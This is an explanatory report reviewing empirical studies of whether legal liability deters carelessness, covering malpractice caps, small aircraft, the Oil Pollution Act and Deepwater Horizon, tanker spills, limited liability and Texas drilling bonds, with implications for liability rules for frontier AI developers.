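### Malpractice caps and patient safety

Most of the natural experiments come from medicine, because each American state sets its own malpractice rules and lawsuits are common. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, patients have sued 31% of American physicians at least once, but more than 70% of these suits end without a payment. The most studied reform is a cap on non-economic damages, which limits what a jury can award for pain and suffering. Patients can usually still recover their medical bills and lost wages in full.

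*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states adopted these caps. According to an earlier abstract posted on Public Citizen's blog, the study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that didn't, and measured safety with government indicators that count harmful events during hospital stays. Relias Media reports that injuries rose after the caps but deaths did not. One possible reason is that death often depends more on the illness than on the care, so a modest decline in care would be harder to see in the death rate.

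This is some of the best evidence that a cap, as opposed to liability in general, makes people less careful. But Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, also looked for worse care after caps and didn't find it. They used a national survey of hospital discharges, which may include too few serious errors in each state to reveal a modest change. Black and Zabinski (2015), in a draft of their own study, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, described the earlier results on malpractice as "weak, often null".

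### Shared liability, standards of care and military immunity

Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, used records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001 to compare two reforms that both seem to favour doctors. Caesarean sections and complications of labour became more common after states capped non-economic damages, but less common after states reformed joint and several liability. That rule lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several defendants; after the reform, each defendant pays only for its own share of the harm. Neither reform had much consistent effect on infants' health.

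The likely explanation is that a doctor who shares liability with a rich hospital can let the hospital pay. Limiting each defendant to its own share removes that protection, so a reform that makes lawsuits less rewarding for patients can still increase what a careless doctor expects to lose, whereas a cap on damages only reduces it. *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) shows that ending joint and several liability can make even judgment-proof parties more careful. The joint liability in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill could make small companies less careful, because one that builds a reckless app on a frontier model might expect the developer to pay for the damage.

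Frakes and Jena also studied changes in how states define negligence. The quality of treatment seems to have improved when states began to expect a higher standard of care, but it didn't measurably decline when they accepted a lower one. Doctors may keep good habits after the law stops requiring them. Like Kornhauser and Schotter's experiment, this suggests that a stated standard has a steadier effect than the risk of having to pay. If the same holds for AI developers, clearer rules about what testing the law requires could matter more than the maximum amount developers might have to pay.

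Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the American military's health system, where liability to some patients is removed entirely. Active-duty soldiers can't sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their family members can, and everyone can sue over care in civilian hospitals. When the military closed a base hospital, its patients had to go elsewhere, so the closures changed which patients could sue for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, although they call the evidence suggestive. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that immunity also reduced the number of diagnostic procedures.

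Doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits, but much of their response seems to be extra tests that don't make patients healthier. A frontier developer could likewise write long safety reports and warnings that protect it in court but leave the model as dangerous as before.

### How much to read into the null results

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the 7 studies of avoidable hospital admissions and readmissions found any. Obstetrics was more evenly divided, with 9 studies finding nothing and 7 finding limited evidence. (Frakes helped write the review as well as the studies of military hospitals and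 standards of care, so these aren't three independent opinions.)

Sage and Underhill (2020) called the review's answer convincing in their editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, but gave several reasons why the studies might miss a real effect. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so even if the threat of lawsuits improves care, the places with the most lawsuits may still have the worst care. Many doctors also don't know the law in their own state, or don't notice when it changes. Patients harmed by negligence often don't sue, and some patients sue without having been harmed by it, which weakens the link between being careful and avoiding lawsuits.

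In a January 2026 review of more than 100 pieces of evidence, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on non-economic damages generally reduce lawsuits, the use of many services and total spending, and attract more doctors, without making patients worse off. They acknowledge that null results are hard to interpret, because they can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too imprecise to find it. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, funded the review, which hasn't been peer reviewed.

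The evidence on insurance premiums suggests one reason why caps on damages might do little harm. Several earlier studies found that caps lowered malpractice premiums, but of three later studies, two found no effect and one found an effect in North Carolina. If an insurer pays the damages and the premium doesn't change, a cap gives the doctor little reason to behave differently. A company that pays its own damages might react much more strongly to the same cap.

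### Liability and new products

Evidence on products mostly concerns innovation rather than safety. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturing firms with different expected liability costs. Higher liability costs went with more product innovation at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. At the average level, liability raised research and development intensity by 15%. Firms that face more lawsuits may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of causation than a study of a change in the law would give. The result still counts against the claim that liability always stifles research.

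Liability can still stop firms from selling things. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden rise in the risk of lawsuits against American suppliers of the polymers used in medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, even though the suppliers patented about as many polymers as before. A supplier with other customers may give up a small, risky market rather than defend itself in court. A frontier developer is in a similar position when it sells access to its model to companies that build medical or legal tools, and heavier liability might lead it to turn those customers away. That would reduce activity, including useful activity, without making the model safer.

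In the later *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that after lawsuits over a medical device, both the defendant and other firms selling that type of device became less likely to introduce new products. Firms didn't cut back on other types of device or slow their patenting. So lawsuits can affect companies that weren't sued, at least if they sell something similar. Neither study measured whether patients were safer, and a device that never reaches the market might have saved lives or caused deaths.

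Direct evidence on whether liability makes designs safer comes mainly from asking companies. Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, drew partly on interviews at three large drug companies. He concluded that liability had encouraged safer medical devices but had also led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally thought beneficial. In the Conference Board's 1987 survey, about 32% of the companies said that liability had led them to make a product's design safer. RAND's interviews with nine manufacturers provide weaker evidence than the report's summary suggests. Gary Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, read the full report and found that liability seemed to have significantly improved design safety at only one of the nine.

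### Small aircraft after 1994

Annual sales of small aircraft in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while lawsuits against their manufacturers multiplied. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ended manufacturers' product liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to estimate that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% when owners and pilots could no longer sue the manufacturer.

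Owners and pilots had become more careful. According to the summary in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), modest decreases in the amount and type of flying were largely responsible for the fall in accidents. Owners retired old aircraft, and pilots flew less at night, wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. People who expect less compensation for an accident have more reason to avoid one.

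This result is strong evidence about victims but almost no evidence about manufacturers. Tabarrok explains in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the law was useful to study because manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them. They couldn't redesign planes they had already sold, so any effect on their care would have to show up in later models, warnings or replacement parts. The result can't show whether a cap would make a frontier developer careless with a model it hasn't released yet.

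The law also concerns people who chose to fly. AVweb's *GARA* lists its exceptions, which include people who weren't aboard the aircraft, so someone at home when a plane crashes into their house can still sue the manufacturer. Congress removed liability towards people who could protect themselves but kept it for strangers, who mostly can't. Some potential victims of AI can also protect themselves. A hospital can back up its records and patch its computers, and might do so more carefully if it knew that it could never recover its losses from an AI developer.

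Rubin and Shepherd found something similar on a larger scale. They compared accidental deaths, other than on the roads, across states that changed their tort laws between 1981 and 2000, and estimated that the reforms were associated with 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest this could be because lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them, or because people take more care when they expect less compensation. However, deaths rose after states changed the rule on payments a victim receives from other sources, such as health insurance. Many laws changed over those 20 years, so it is hard to be confident that the reforms caused the difference.

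### Gary Schwartz's verdict

In 1994, Schwartz, a law professor, surveyed the evidence on tort law by sector. He rejected the strong claim that liability deters as thoroughly as economic models predict, because drivers, doctors and manufacturers were still careless far too often. He accepted a moderate claim, that liability deters a significant amount but much less than the models predict.

Schwartz's best numbers come from road accidents and medicine. Quebec replaced lawsuits over road injuries with guaranteed compensation, and two studies estimated that fatal accidents then rose by 7% and 10%. One of them attributed the rise to insurance no longer costing teenagers more, rather than to the end of lawsuits. Results were mixed in American states that only partly replaced lawsuits. Four studies between 1985 and 1992 found no increase in accidents, while a 1994 study found 18% more deaths where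 the new rules blocked a quarter of claims. In medicine, Harvard researchers estimated that liability had reduced negligent injuries in New York hospitals by about 30%. Schwartz calculated that a reduction of that size could justify the whole malpractice system, which cost about $15 billion nationally in 1984, by preventing perhaps $19.5 billion of harm.

The survey also includes cases where a company changed course after one event. In December 1993, a St. Louis jury awarded $78 million over a collision involving a Domino's Pizza driver. The company then dropped its promise to deliver within 30 minutes and admitted that the verdict had influenced the decision. Domino's gave up an advantage in speed because of liability, which is roughly what a frontier developer would have to do. But it did so after an accident and a verdict, and it wasn't in a winner-take-all competition.

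American chemical companies are closer to the case of a rare disaster. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, they greatly improved how they stored hazardous chemicals. According to the research Schwartz cites, they did so partly from fear of "massive tort liability" and partly because of new regulation. The regulations made companies report what they stored, which made them more aware of what they could be sued for. But the risk became vivid to them only after a catastrophe at somebody else's plant, and nobody knows how much they would have done without the regulations.

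Schwartz thought that economists wasted effort on fine-tuning liability rules, since real people don't respond precisely enough for the details to matter. If he is right, the thresholds in examples like the one with the $1 billion cap would rarely affect what developers do, even if the direction is correct. Later work hasn't settled whether liability deters at all. A Jotwell review of an early version of Zabinski and Black's paper, written about four decades after economists made deterrence central to tort law, called the answer "maddeningly inconclusive".

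### Sorting the results

| Setting | Who was hurt | How often | Who usually paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on malpractice awards | Patients | Often | Insurers | Disputed: more non-fatal injuries, or no change |
| Road accidents in Quebec | Often strangers | Often | Insurers | 7% to 10% more fatal accidents after lawsuits ended |
| Medical devices | Patients | Varies | Manufacturers, some with insurance | Fewer new products after lawsuits |
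| Small aircraft over 18 years old | Owners, pilots and passengers | Regularly | Manufacturers and their insurers | 13.6% lower chance of an accident after liability ended |
| Chemical storage after Bhopal | Neighbours of the plant | Very rarely | The company, as far as it could | Safer storage, partly because of regulation |

Customers can sometimes protect themselves, as the pilots did, and Polinsky and Shavell would add that customers' choices already push companies to be careful. Reducing liability to customers may therefore do little harm, and the weakest evidence that liability deters carelessness comes from settings where the victims were customers. But some customers can't protect themselves, such as surgical patients, who can't monitor the surgeon while under anaesthetic.

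Safety staff win arguments more easily when harm is frequent. A supermarket chain's risk manager told Schwartz that his bosses often rejected safety proposals that promised only goodwill, but usually approved one if he could point to a recent claim that it would have prevented. When disasters are rare, there is seldom such a claim to point to. Bhopal is the only rare disaster in the table, and it isn't a controlled comparison.

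Insurance probably matters more than either. Schwartz notes that most doctors had broad coverage whose price didn't depend on their own record. But many large manufacturers and hospitals insured themselves, so they kept the savings from preventing accidents. Malpractice caps are therefore a weak test of how a large company would respond to liability. With little insurance against catastrophes, a frontier developer would bear much of the cost of one itself, up to the value of its assets.

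### What carries over to frontier AI

Injuries to chatbot users resemble the cases economists have studied because the victims are mostly customers, lawsuits are already common, and chat logs provide evidence much as medical charts do. A cap on pain and suffering awards in those lawsuits might increase non-fatal injuries without visibly changing deaths, the effect Zabinski and Black found, or it might have no effect.

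A limit of several billion dollars on liability for a disaster differs from a malpractice cap, which limits only part of what one patient can collect. Malpractice caps also apply to a profession with long-established standards, where a hospital doesn't fall behind its competitors because a nurse counts the surgical instruments twice. Frontier developers lack such standards and are competing with rivals, and a disaster could harm millions of strangers.

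Even if some countries adopted caps and others didn't, this method couldn't detect the effect on AI catastrophes soon enough to be useful. Five developers that each had a 1% yearly chance of causing one would together cause about one every 20 years. If caps doubled the risk, there would be one every 10 years, and researchers would need many decades of data to detect the difference. They would have to study developers' precautions instead, or an industry such as offshore oil drilling, where spills are rare, strangers bear much of the damage, and American law capped companies' liability for it.

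## Oil spill liability caps and offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made companies strictly liable for cleaning up their spills and for damages such as lost business income and harm to natural resources. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* explains that the act also replaced the liability limits in an earlier law with much higher ones. The U.S. Code limits the liability of the company responsible for an offshore drilling facility to "all removal costs plus $75,000,000", so the cap applies to damages but not to the clean-up.

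The company could lose the cap, and several other costs fell outside it.

- The cap doesn't apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill. Under the U.S. Code, a breach by a contractor counts too.
- A company also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with the clean-up.
- The Federal Register (2014) notes that the $75 million limit covers only damages under the Act itself. Civil fines under the Clean Water Act and criminal penalties come on top, and the Act left states free to impose liability of their own.

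Above the cap, victims could claim up to $1 billion per spill from a federal trust fund, which the whole industry financed through a tax of 8 cents on each barrel of oil. A company that paid more than it owed could ask the fund to reimburse it. The Act also required companies to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of their worst possible spill.

### What critics of the cap argued in 2010

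On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while its crew was finishing BP's Macondo well, 49 miles off Louisiana. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. That June, the economist Michael Greenstone told a congressional committee that the liability cap had given oil companies a reason to cut corners. Greenstone (2010), in *Liability and Financial Responsibility for Oil Spills Under the Oil Pollution Act*, called this a classic case of moral hazard, in which people act differently because someone else bears the consequences. He argued that regulators can't make up for this because companies know much more than the government about their own wells.

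Greenstone thought the cap affected where companies drilled as well as how carefully. Suppose a well would earn $100 million after all other costs, but has a 1% chance of a spill that does $20 billion of damage to fishing, tourism and wildlife. With full liability, the expected damages are $200 million, and the company doesn't drill. With the $75 million cap, they are $750,000, and it does. The cap subsidizes drilling most where a spill would do the most harm, such as near a coast.

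Commentators with very different politics agreed. Plummer (2010) made the same point about risky behaviour in *Who Should Pay for the Gulf Oil Spill*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. In *Oil Spill Liability*, the conservative Heritage Foundation accepted that BP seemed to be paying for its mistakes, but was more concerned about the cap's effect on the rest of the industry. Their agreement isn't independent evidence, because they were all applying the standard economic model. Greenstone himself said of the blowout, "We cannot know whether the result would have been different without the cap".

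### What BP paid, and what it could have expected to pay

BP waived the cap. It promised early on to pay "all legitimate claims", although Plummer reports that the president of BP America wouldn't tell Congress what that meant. In June 2010 it agreed with the White House to put $20 billion into a compensation fund. By early 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*, BP expected the spill to cost it about $41 billion. By 2018 the total had reached roughly $65 billion, including a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and the Gulf states.

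The waiver probably made little legal difference. In September 2014 Carl Barbier, the federal judge handling the lawsuits, ruled that BP had been grossly negligent, which would almost certainly have removed the cap anyway. Even if the cap had held, BP would still have faced a large bill. Subtracting the whole $20 billion fund from BP's early estimate leaves $21 billion, much of it for clean-up and penalties that the cap never covered.

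BP couldn't have known in advance how a court would rule, so the cap might still have affected its decisions. In the $100 million well example, the company drills only if it thinks the cap is more likely than not to survive a spill. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that a court will find gross negligence or a rule violation, its expected damages are about $160 million and it doesn't drill.

When safety rules are loose, a company can take large risks without breaking one, so the cap is more likely to hold unless a court finds gross negligence. Federal regulations didn't require the pressure test that BP's team misread just before the blowout, and they had few detailed requirements for testing cement. They normally limited the depth of a certain cement plug to 1,000 feet below the seabed, but the regulator let BP put it 3,300 feet down. A cap on AI developers' liability with a similar exception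 for breaking rules would have the same weakness, since few laws govern how they build or test a model.

Even so, an oil company as rich as BP had little reason to plan on losing only $75 million. It would have had to assume that a huge spill could happen without anyone on the rig breaking a rule, that the clean-up would be cheap, and that the government would not press it to pay more while deciding whether to grant it new leases. The cap may have made BP somewhat less careful, but this case provides no direct evidence that it did.

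### How BP's partners and contractors fared

BP leased the rig from Transocean and hired Halliburton to cement the well. Early lawsuits against all three included claims of negligent operation of the rig, a badly designed blowout preventer and careless cementing, according to *BP Oil Spill* (2011). Judge Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. Transocean paid the federal government $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties, and Halliburton agreed to pay about $1.1 billion to settle most of the private claims against it.

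BP's partners helped fund the well but didn't run it. Anadarko owned 25% of the well and settled with BP for $4 billion. A subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui owned 10% and paid about $1.1 billion. Both paid far more than a share of the $75 million liability cap, but Anadarko's payment was about a tenth of BP's early estimate of the spill's cost, well below its 25% share of the oil. An investor in that position has less reason to ask hard questions about safety than the company that runs the well.

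### The decisions that led to the blowout

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, concluded in its January 2011 report that better management would have prevented the blowout. It blamed failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean that cast doubt on safety across the industry.

The National Commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk. Each had a safer alternative, and seven saved time. BP didn't wait for more centralizers, which keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can fill the space around it. It also skipped a test that could have shown whether the cement had sealed the well. Halliburton apparently pumped the cement before it had results showing that the mixture was stable. The National Commission couldn't say whether anyone had knowingly chosen a riskier option to save money,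 but it found no sign that the people responsible had formally compared the risks.

Transocean had also had a near miss in December 2009, when gas entered a well under another of its rigs, in the North Sea, after the crew had run a similar pressure test and declared it a success. The crew shut the well in time, but the incident caused 11 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million. The company wrote a presentation about it that, by its own account, never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. This bears on Weil's proposal to punish near misses, because the financial loss was not enough to get the warning to another of the company's rigs.

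BP's case is therefore hard to reconcile with the deterrence premise. The company stood to lose tens of billions of dollars, far more than the value of the time it saved, and its staff still took the shortcuts. The National Commission thought that years without a major crisis, combined with very high profits from deepwater oil, had given the industry a false sense of security. This fits Ball's argument that managers avoid thinking about extreme costs. The engineers choosing a cement test weren't thinking about the company's balance sheet, and nobody made them write down what a mistake would cost.

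A single disaster can't show how many others the fear of liability prevented. Companies drilled thousands of wells in the Gulf in these decades, and when a company prevented a disaster by waiting for its test results, there was nothing for a commission to investigate. The blowout shows that large potential damages don't guarantee care, but measuring how much care they lead companies to take requires comparing companies or periods.

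### Small operators and the attempt to raise the cap

After the spill, Senator Robert Menendez introduced a bill to raise the liability cap from $75 million to $10 billion. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told Congress that insurers couldn't cover that much. He warned that the increase could push drillers out of American waters, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Liability Cap Hike Could Drive Drillers Out of U.S. Waters, Institute Warns* (2010). The worry was mostly about smaller companies, because one as large as BP can insure itself.

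Greenstone replied that a higher cap would raise costs for careless companies of any size and let the market separate them from careful ones. That is too optimistic, because a careful small company may still have to buy insurance that a careful large one doesn't need, and an insurer that can't judge its safety will charge it for the average risk. The National Commission saw some merit in both positions. It didn't want to force out small companies that could drill safely and pay for a spill, but it thought the others "should not be allowed to make others pay for the costs of their accidents".

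Raising the cap wouldn't by itself make a small company more careful about a disaster. Suppose a driller worth $500 million causes a blowout that costs $3 billion to clean up. The clean-up alone would bankrupt it, with or without a cap on damages. The cap does matter to this driller in a medium-sized spill. If the clean-up costs $20 million and the damages are $300 million, it pays $95 million with the $75 million cap on damages and $320 million without it. A cap of this kind can therefore weaken a small company's incentive to prevent accidents it could have paid for.

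For this reason, both Greenstone and the National Commission wanted a higher cap to come with stronger proof that the company could pay. Greenstone also warned that companies might otherwise split themselves into smaller entities and use bankruptcy to escape liability. Onshore drillers in Texas, which made them post more security, provide a more direct test. To ease the burden on small companies, the National Commission suggested that Congress could raise the limits gradually, or that drillers could pay into a mutual insurance pool that charged riskier companies more.

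A compromise in the Senate also included a pool, funded by all drilling companies, that would have covered damages above $250 million. The Progressive Policy Institute objected that a careless company's competitors would then pay for most of a large spill. The existing trust fund had the same flaw, because every barrel was taxed at the same rate no matter how careful the company drilling for it was. An industry fund for AI disasters would repeat the mistake if it charged every developer the same rate.

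Congress never passed the increase. The Act requires the president to adjust the limit for inflation at least every three years, but the limit was still $75 million in 2010, twenty years after Congress set it. Regulators have since raised it for inflation. FindLaw's *What limit of liability applies to my offshore facility* (2025) gives the limit as $137.7 million in January 2025, about 0.2% of what the Macondo spill cost BP.

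### Do smaller companies have more accidents?

If companies take less care when they have less to lose, small drillers should have worse safety records than large ones. Two studies of the Gulf of Mexico looked for this pattern and didn't find it.

Iledare, Pulsipher and colleagues (1997), in *Oil Spills, Workplace Safety and Firm Size*, studied offshore platforms at a time when major oil companies were leaving more of the Gulf to smaller independent ones. On average, the independents had a slightly better safety record than the majors, though many people had expected them to be less careful. Government inspections significantly reduced both accidents and spills, but the inspecting agency had paid for the study.

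*Oil Spills, Workplace Safety, and Firm Size* (Jablonowski, 2001) examined drilling and well repairs rather than production, using data on 2,852 leases between 1990 and 1998. Of these, 154 had a spill, an injury or a loss of control over a well. Deeper wells and wells that reached further sideways had more incidents, but the type of company made no significant difference. Jablonowski had expected companies that sold petrol under their own brand to be safer, since bad publicity could lose them customers. Nearly all of those companies were also large, so the study had to treat size and brand as one characteristic and couldn't separate the effects of reputation and wealth. The estimate is also imprecise enough that large companies could have had anywhere from about a quarter fewer incidents than small ones to 50% more.

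These results count against the idea that small companies are careless in general. They don't show that liability has no effect, because most incidents were probably small enough that any company could pay for them. A worker's broken leg costs a small driller about as much as it costs BP. Wealth should matter most for a blowout that could bankrupt one company but not another, and there were too few of those to study.

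Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden (2013), in *The impact of water depth on safety and environmental performance*, found that incidents on Gulf platforms between 1996 and 2010 were more common in deeper water, even after adjusting for the platform's age and output. Companies moved into much deeper water during those years. Greenstone's theory would predict some of that movement, but the cap didn't change in the period, while new technology opened up large, previously unreachable reserves. The move alone therefore doesn't show how much the cap contributed.

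### Tanker spills after 1990

The best before-and-after comparison comes from ships. The Act sharply raised the liability of tankers and barges but kept a limit that depended on the vessel's size and did not apply in cases of gross negligence. At the original rate of $1,200 per gross ton, the limit for a tanker of 100,000 gross tons was $120 million. This is one of the few cases in which a legislature raised a cap on liability for disasters, and spills became rarer afterwards.

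Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, counted spills from tankers and barges in American waters from 1976 to 2004. They adjusted for the amount of oil shipped, the number and average size of tankers, and the price of oil, because owners take better care of a valuable cargo. They estimated that from 1991, when the Oil Pollution Act took effect, spills of more than 10,000 gallons were about 63% less common than these factors would predict. For all spills of more than 1,000 gallons, the reduction was about 45%.

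The Act also required tankers to have double hulls, which make a collision or grounding less likely to tear open a cargo tank. If those hulls explained the fall, it would not be evidence that liability had an effect. Homan and Steiner therefore included the share of the world's tankers with double hulls as a separate factor, and the 63% is their estimate after accounting for it.

The timing supports them. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reports that only 10% of the world's tankers had double hulls in 1994, up from 4% in 1990, and that the law didn't force any single-hulled ship out of service until 1995. Yet spills in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, and no tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons in those years. The report concludes that double hulls couldn't have caused the decline.

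Something other than double hulls reduced the spills, but it may not have been liability. The committee also credited tougher inspections by ports, the societies that certify ships, and the companies that hire them. Homan and Steiner's figure captures the effects of everything that changed from 1991 onwards, including these inspections and the shock of the Exxon Valdez spill. Spills had already been falling before the Act, and the study has no comparison group, such as ships in other countries' waters. Homan and Steiner had both worked for the Coast Guard, which wrote most of the rules under the Act.

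Some of the measured effect of double hulls may also be an effect of liability, because a shipowner who fears large spill liability might buy a double-hulled ship before the law requires it. *Shipper support was key to OPA 90's success*, an article in the trade magazine WorkBoat, reports that most inland and coastal barge operators fitted double hulls well before their deadlines. But their customers wanted safer barges too, as the title suggests.

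The National Research Council found that some major oil companies had left the tanker business, in large part to avoid the risk of huge damages, and that independent owners had taken over a larger share of the fleet. The oil was still shipped, but by owners who might have had less money to pay for a spill. People in the oil shipping business generally believed that the ships trading with the United States had improved in recent years, but the Council's committee didn't have enough data to confirm it. Frontier developers could similarly leave the riskiest uses of their models to smaller companies that would go bankrupt after a disaster.

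The tanker evidence makes it plausible that raising a low cap, together with tighter inspection, makes spills much rarer. The evidence is stronger for ordinary large spills than for the worst ones, because a 10,000-gallon spill is less than a thousandth the size of the Exxon Valdez's, and five years without a spill of over a million gallons could partly be luck. For the rarest disasters, the main evidence from the oil industry is still Macondo, where the company stood to lose tens of billions of dollars and nobody on the team making the decisions had to weigh those losses.

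## Shareholders: limited liability, diversified portfolios and reputational losses

BP's share price roughly halved in about two months after the Macondo oil spill, and the company suspended its dividend. But no shareholder could lose more than their shares were worth, however large the spill, because the owners of a company don't owe its debts. This rule, called limited liability, protects parent companies that own subsidiaries as well as people who own shares.

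Limited liability can make tail risk attractive to owners, which is the judgment-proof problem from the shareholders' point of view. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $200 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $2 billion, so society is better off if the developer waits. But the shareholders can lose only $10 billion in an accident, an expected loss of $100 million, so early release leaves them $900 million ahead on average.

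The usual defence of limited liability is that it lets people invest without watching managers closely and spread their money over many companies. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, note that a parent company gets few of these benefits because it already controls the subsidiary. Courts are therefore sometimes willing to make a parent, but not individual shareholders, pay a subsidiary's debts.

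### Why diversified investors might want more risk, or less

A founder whose whole fortune is in one company has good reason to fear its failure, while a pension fund with 0.2% of its money there would barely notice. Venture capital funds tolerate failure even more, since they expect most of their companies to fail and a few big winners to cover the losses. Investors like these may prefer a developer that takes a large gamble to a more cautious one.

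The same pension fund would lose money if the gamble damaged the whole economy, because it owns shares in other companies too. Suppose a delay costs a developer $2 billion and halves a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy $100 billion of the developer's value and $1 trillion of the value of other listed companies. For someone who owns only the developer, the delay saves $500 million on average, which is less than it costs. For a fund that owns 5% of every company, it saves $275 million on average and costs $100 million. The cost to the fund would be even lower if some of the business the developer loses went to rivals the fund also owns.

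Armour and Gordon (2014) argued in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* that paying bank executives in their own bank's shares led them to take risks that hurt diversified shareholders.

I think the argument is sound, but it applies only if an investor has both a broad portfolio and some power over the developer.

Few diversified investors have that power over frontier developers, where founders or special governance bodies mostly hold voting control. A diversified fund also counts deaths and suffering only to the extent that they lower share prices.

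### Parent companies and toxic waste

Akey and Appel studied what happened when American law gave some parent companies more protection. The Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even sites that closed long ago, at an average cost of $43 million each. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made a parent pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

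The ruling changed little in regions whose courts already took the narrow view, so Akey and Appel could compare plants there with plants in the other regions. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases to the ground rose 5% to 9% more at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. The rise was about 17% where the parent was a listed company. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional change such as a local boom probably didn't cause the rise.

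The subsidiaries took less precaution, cutting their efforts to reduce pollution in the production process by 15% to 17%, but didn't increase their activity by producing more or hiring more people. The effect was strongest among subsidiaries in weak financial health, whose parents were the most likely to have faced a bill. It was also driven by companies whose executive pay rewarded a volatile share price, as stock options do.

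This is probably the best evidence from any industry that companies take less care when the law limits what their owners can lose. It is also evidence that companies respond to payments far in the future, because a clean-up bill may arrive decades after the pollution. But the pollution was routine, and companies knew roughly how much they were releasing. Nobody at a frontier developer has comparable knowledge of how close a model is to causing a disaster.

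### Bonds for Texas oil producers

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the opposite change, in which Texas made small companies' owners face more of the cost of accidents. An oil producer that abandons a well without plugging it with cement can contaminate groundwater, and many producers were too small to pay for the damage. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed for violations of oil and gas rules, most often because the company had gone out of business.

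A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond, which in practice meant paying an insurer to promise the state money if the producer failed to clean up. A low-risk company with five wells might pay $330 a year for its bond, and a high-risk one $2,475. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal date depended only on when the company had first registered. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that met the rule early with similar ones that met it later.

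An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), estimates that the rule pushed about 6% of producers out of the market immediately, on top of the roughly 9% that would have left in a normal year. Those that left were mostly small and were more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil output by about 4%, while the largest 20% didn't change theirs. Abandoned wells, blowouts and breaches of the water rules all became less common. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), breaches fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones.

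This result differs from the studies of the Gulf of Mexico, which found no clear link between a company's size and its safety. The Texas companies were much smaller. Four-fifths earned less than $1.4 million a year, so an ordinary cleanup could bankrupt them. Frontier developers look more like the largest producers, which didn't react to the law, unless the harm is large enough to bankrupt them too. The law also worked by bringing in insurers who could check a producer's record and price the risk, which insurers can't yet do well for AI.

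### Selling the hazard to someone smaller

Owners can also respond to liability by moving dangerous work to a company with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (2002), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, a reprint of a 1990 article, studied hazards such as workplace exposure to carcinogens, where the disease appears many years later and a small company may have closed by then. They linked the tougher liability rules of the 1970s to a marked change in the number of small corporations entering risky industries between 1967 and 1980, and concluded that large companies might be divesting hazardous work to avoid claims.

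The evidence is suggestive at best. Boomhower points out that comparisons between industries can't rule out the effects of other differences between them. Higher liability also raises prices, which could attract new companies that fully intend to pay for the harm they do.

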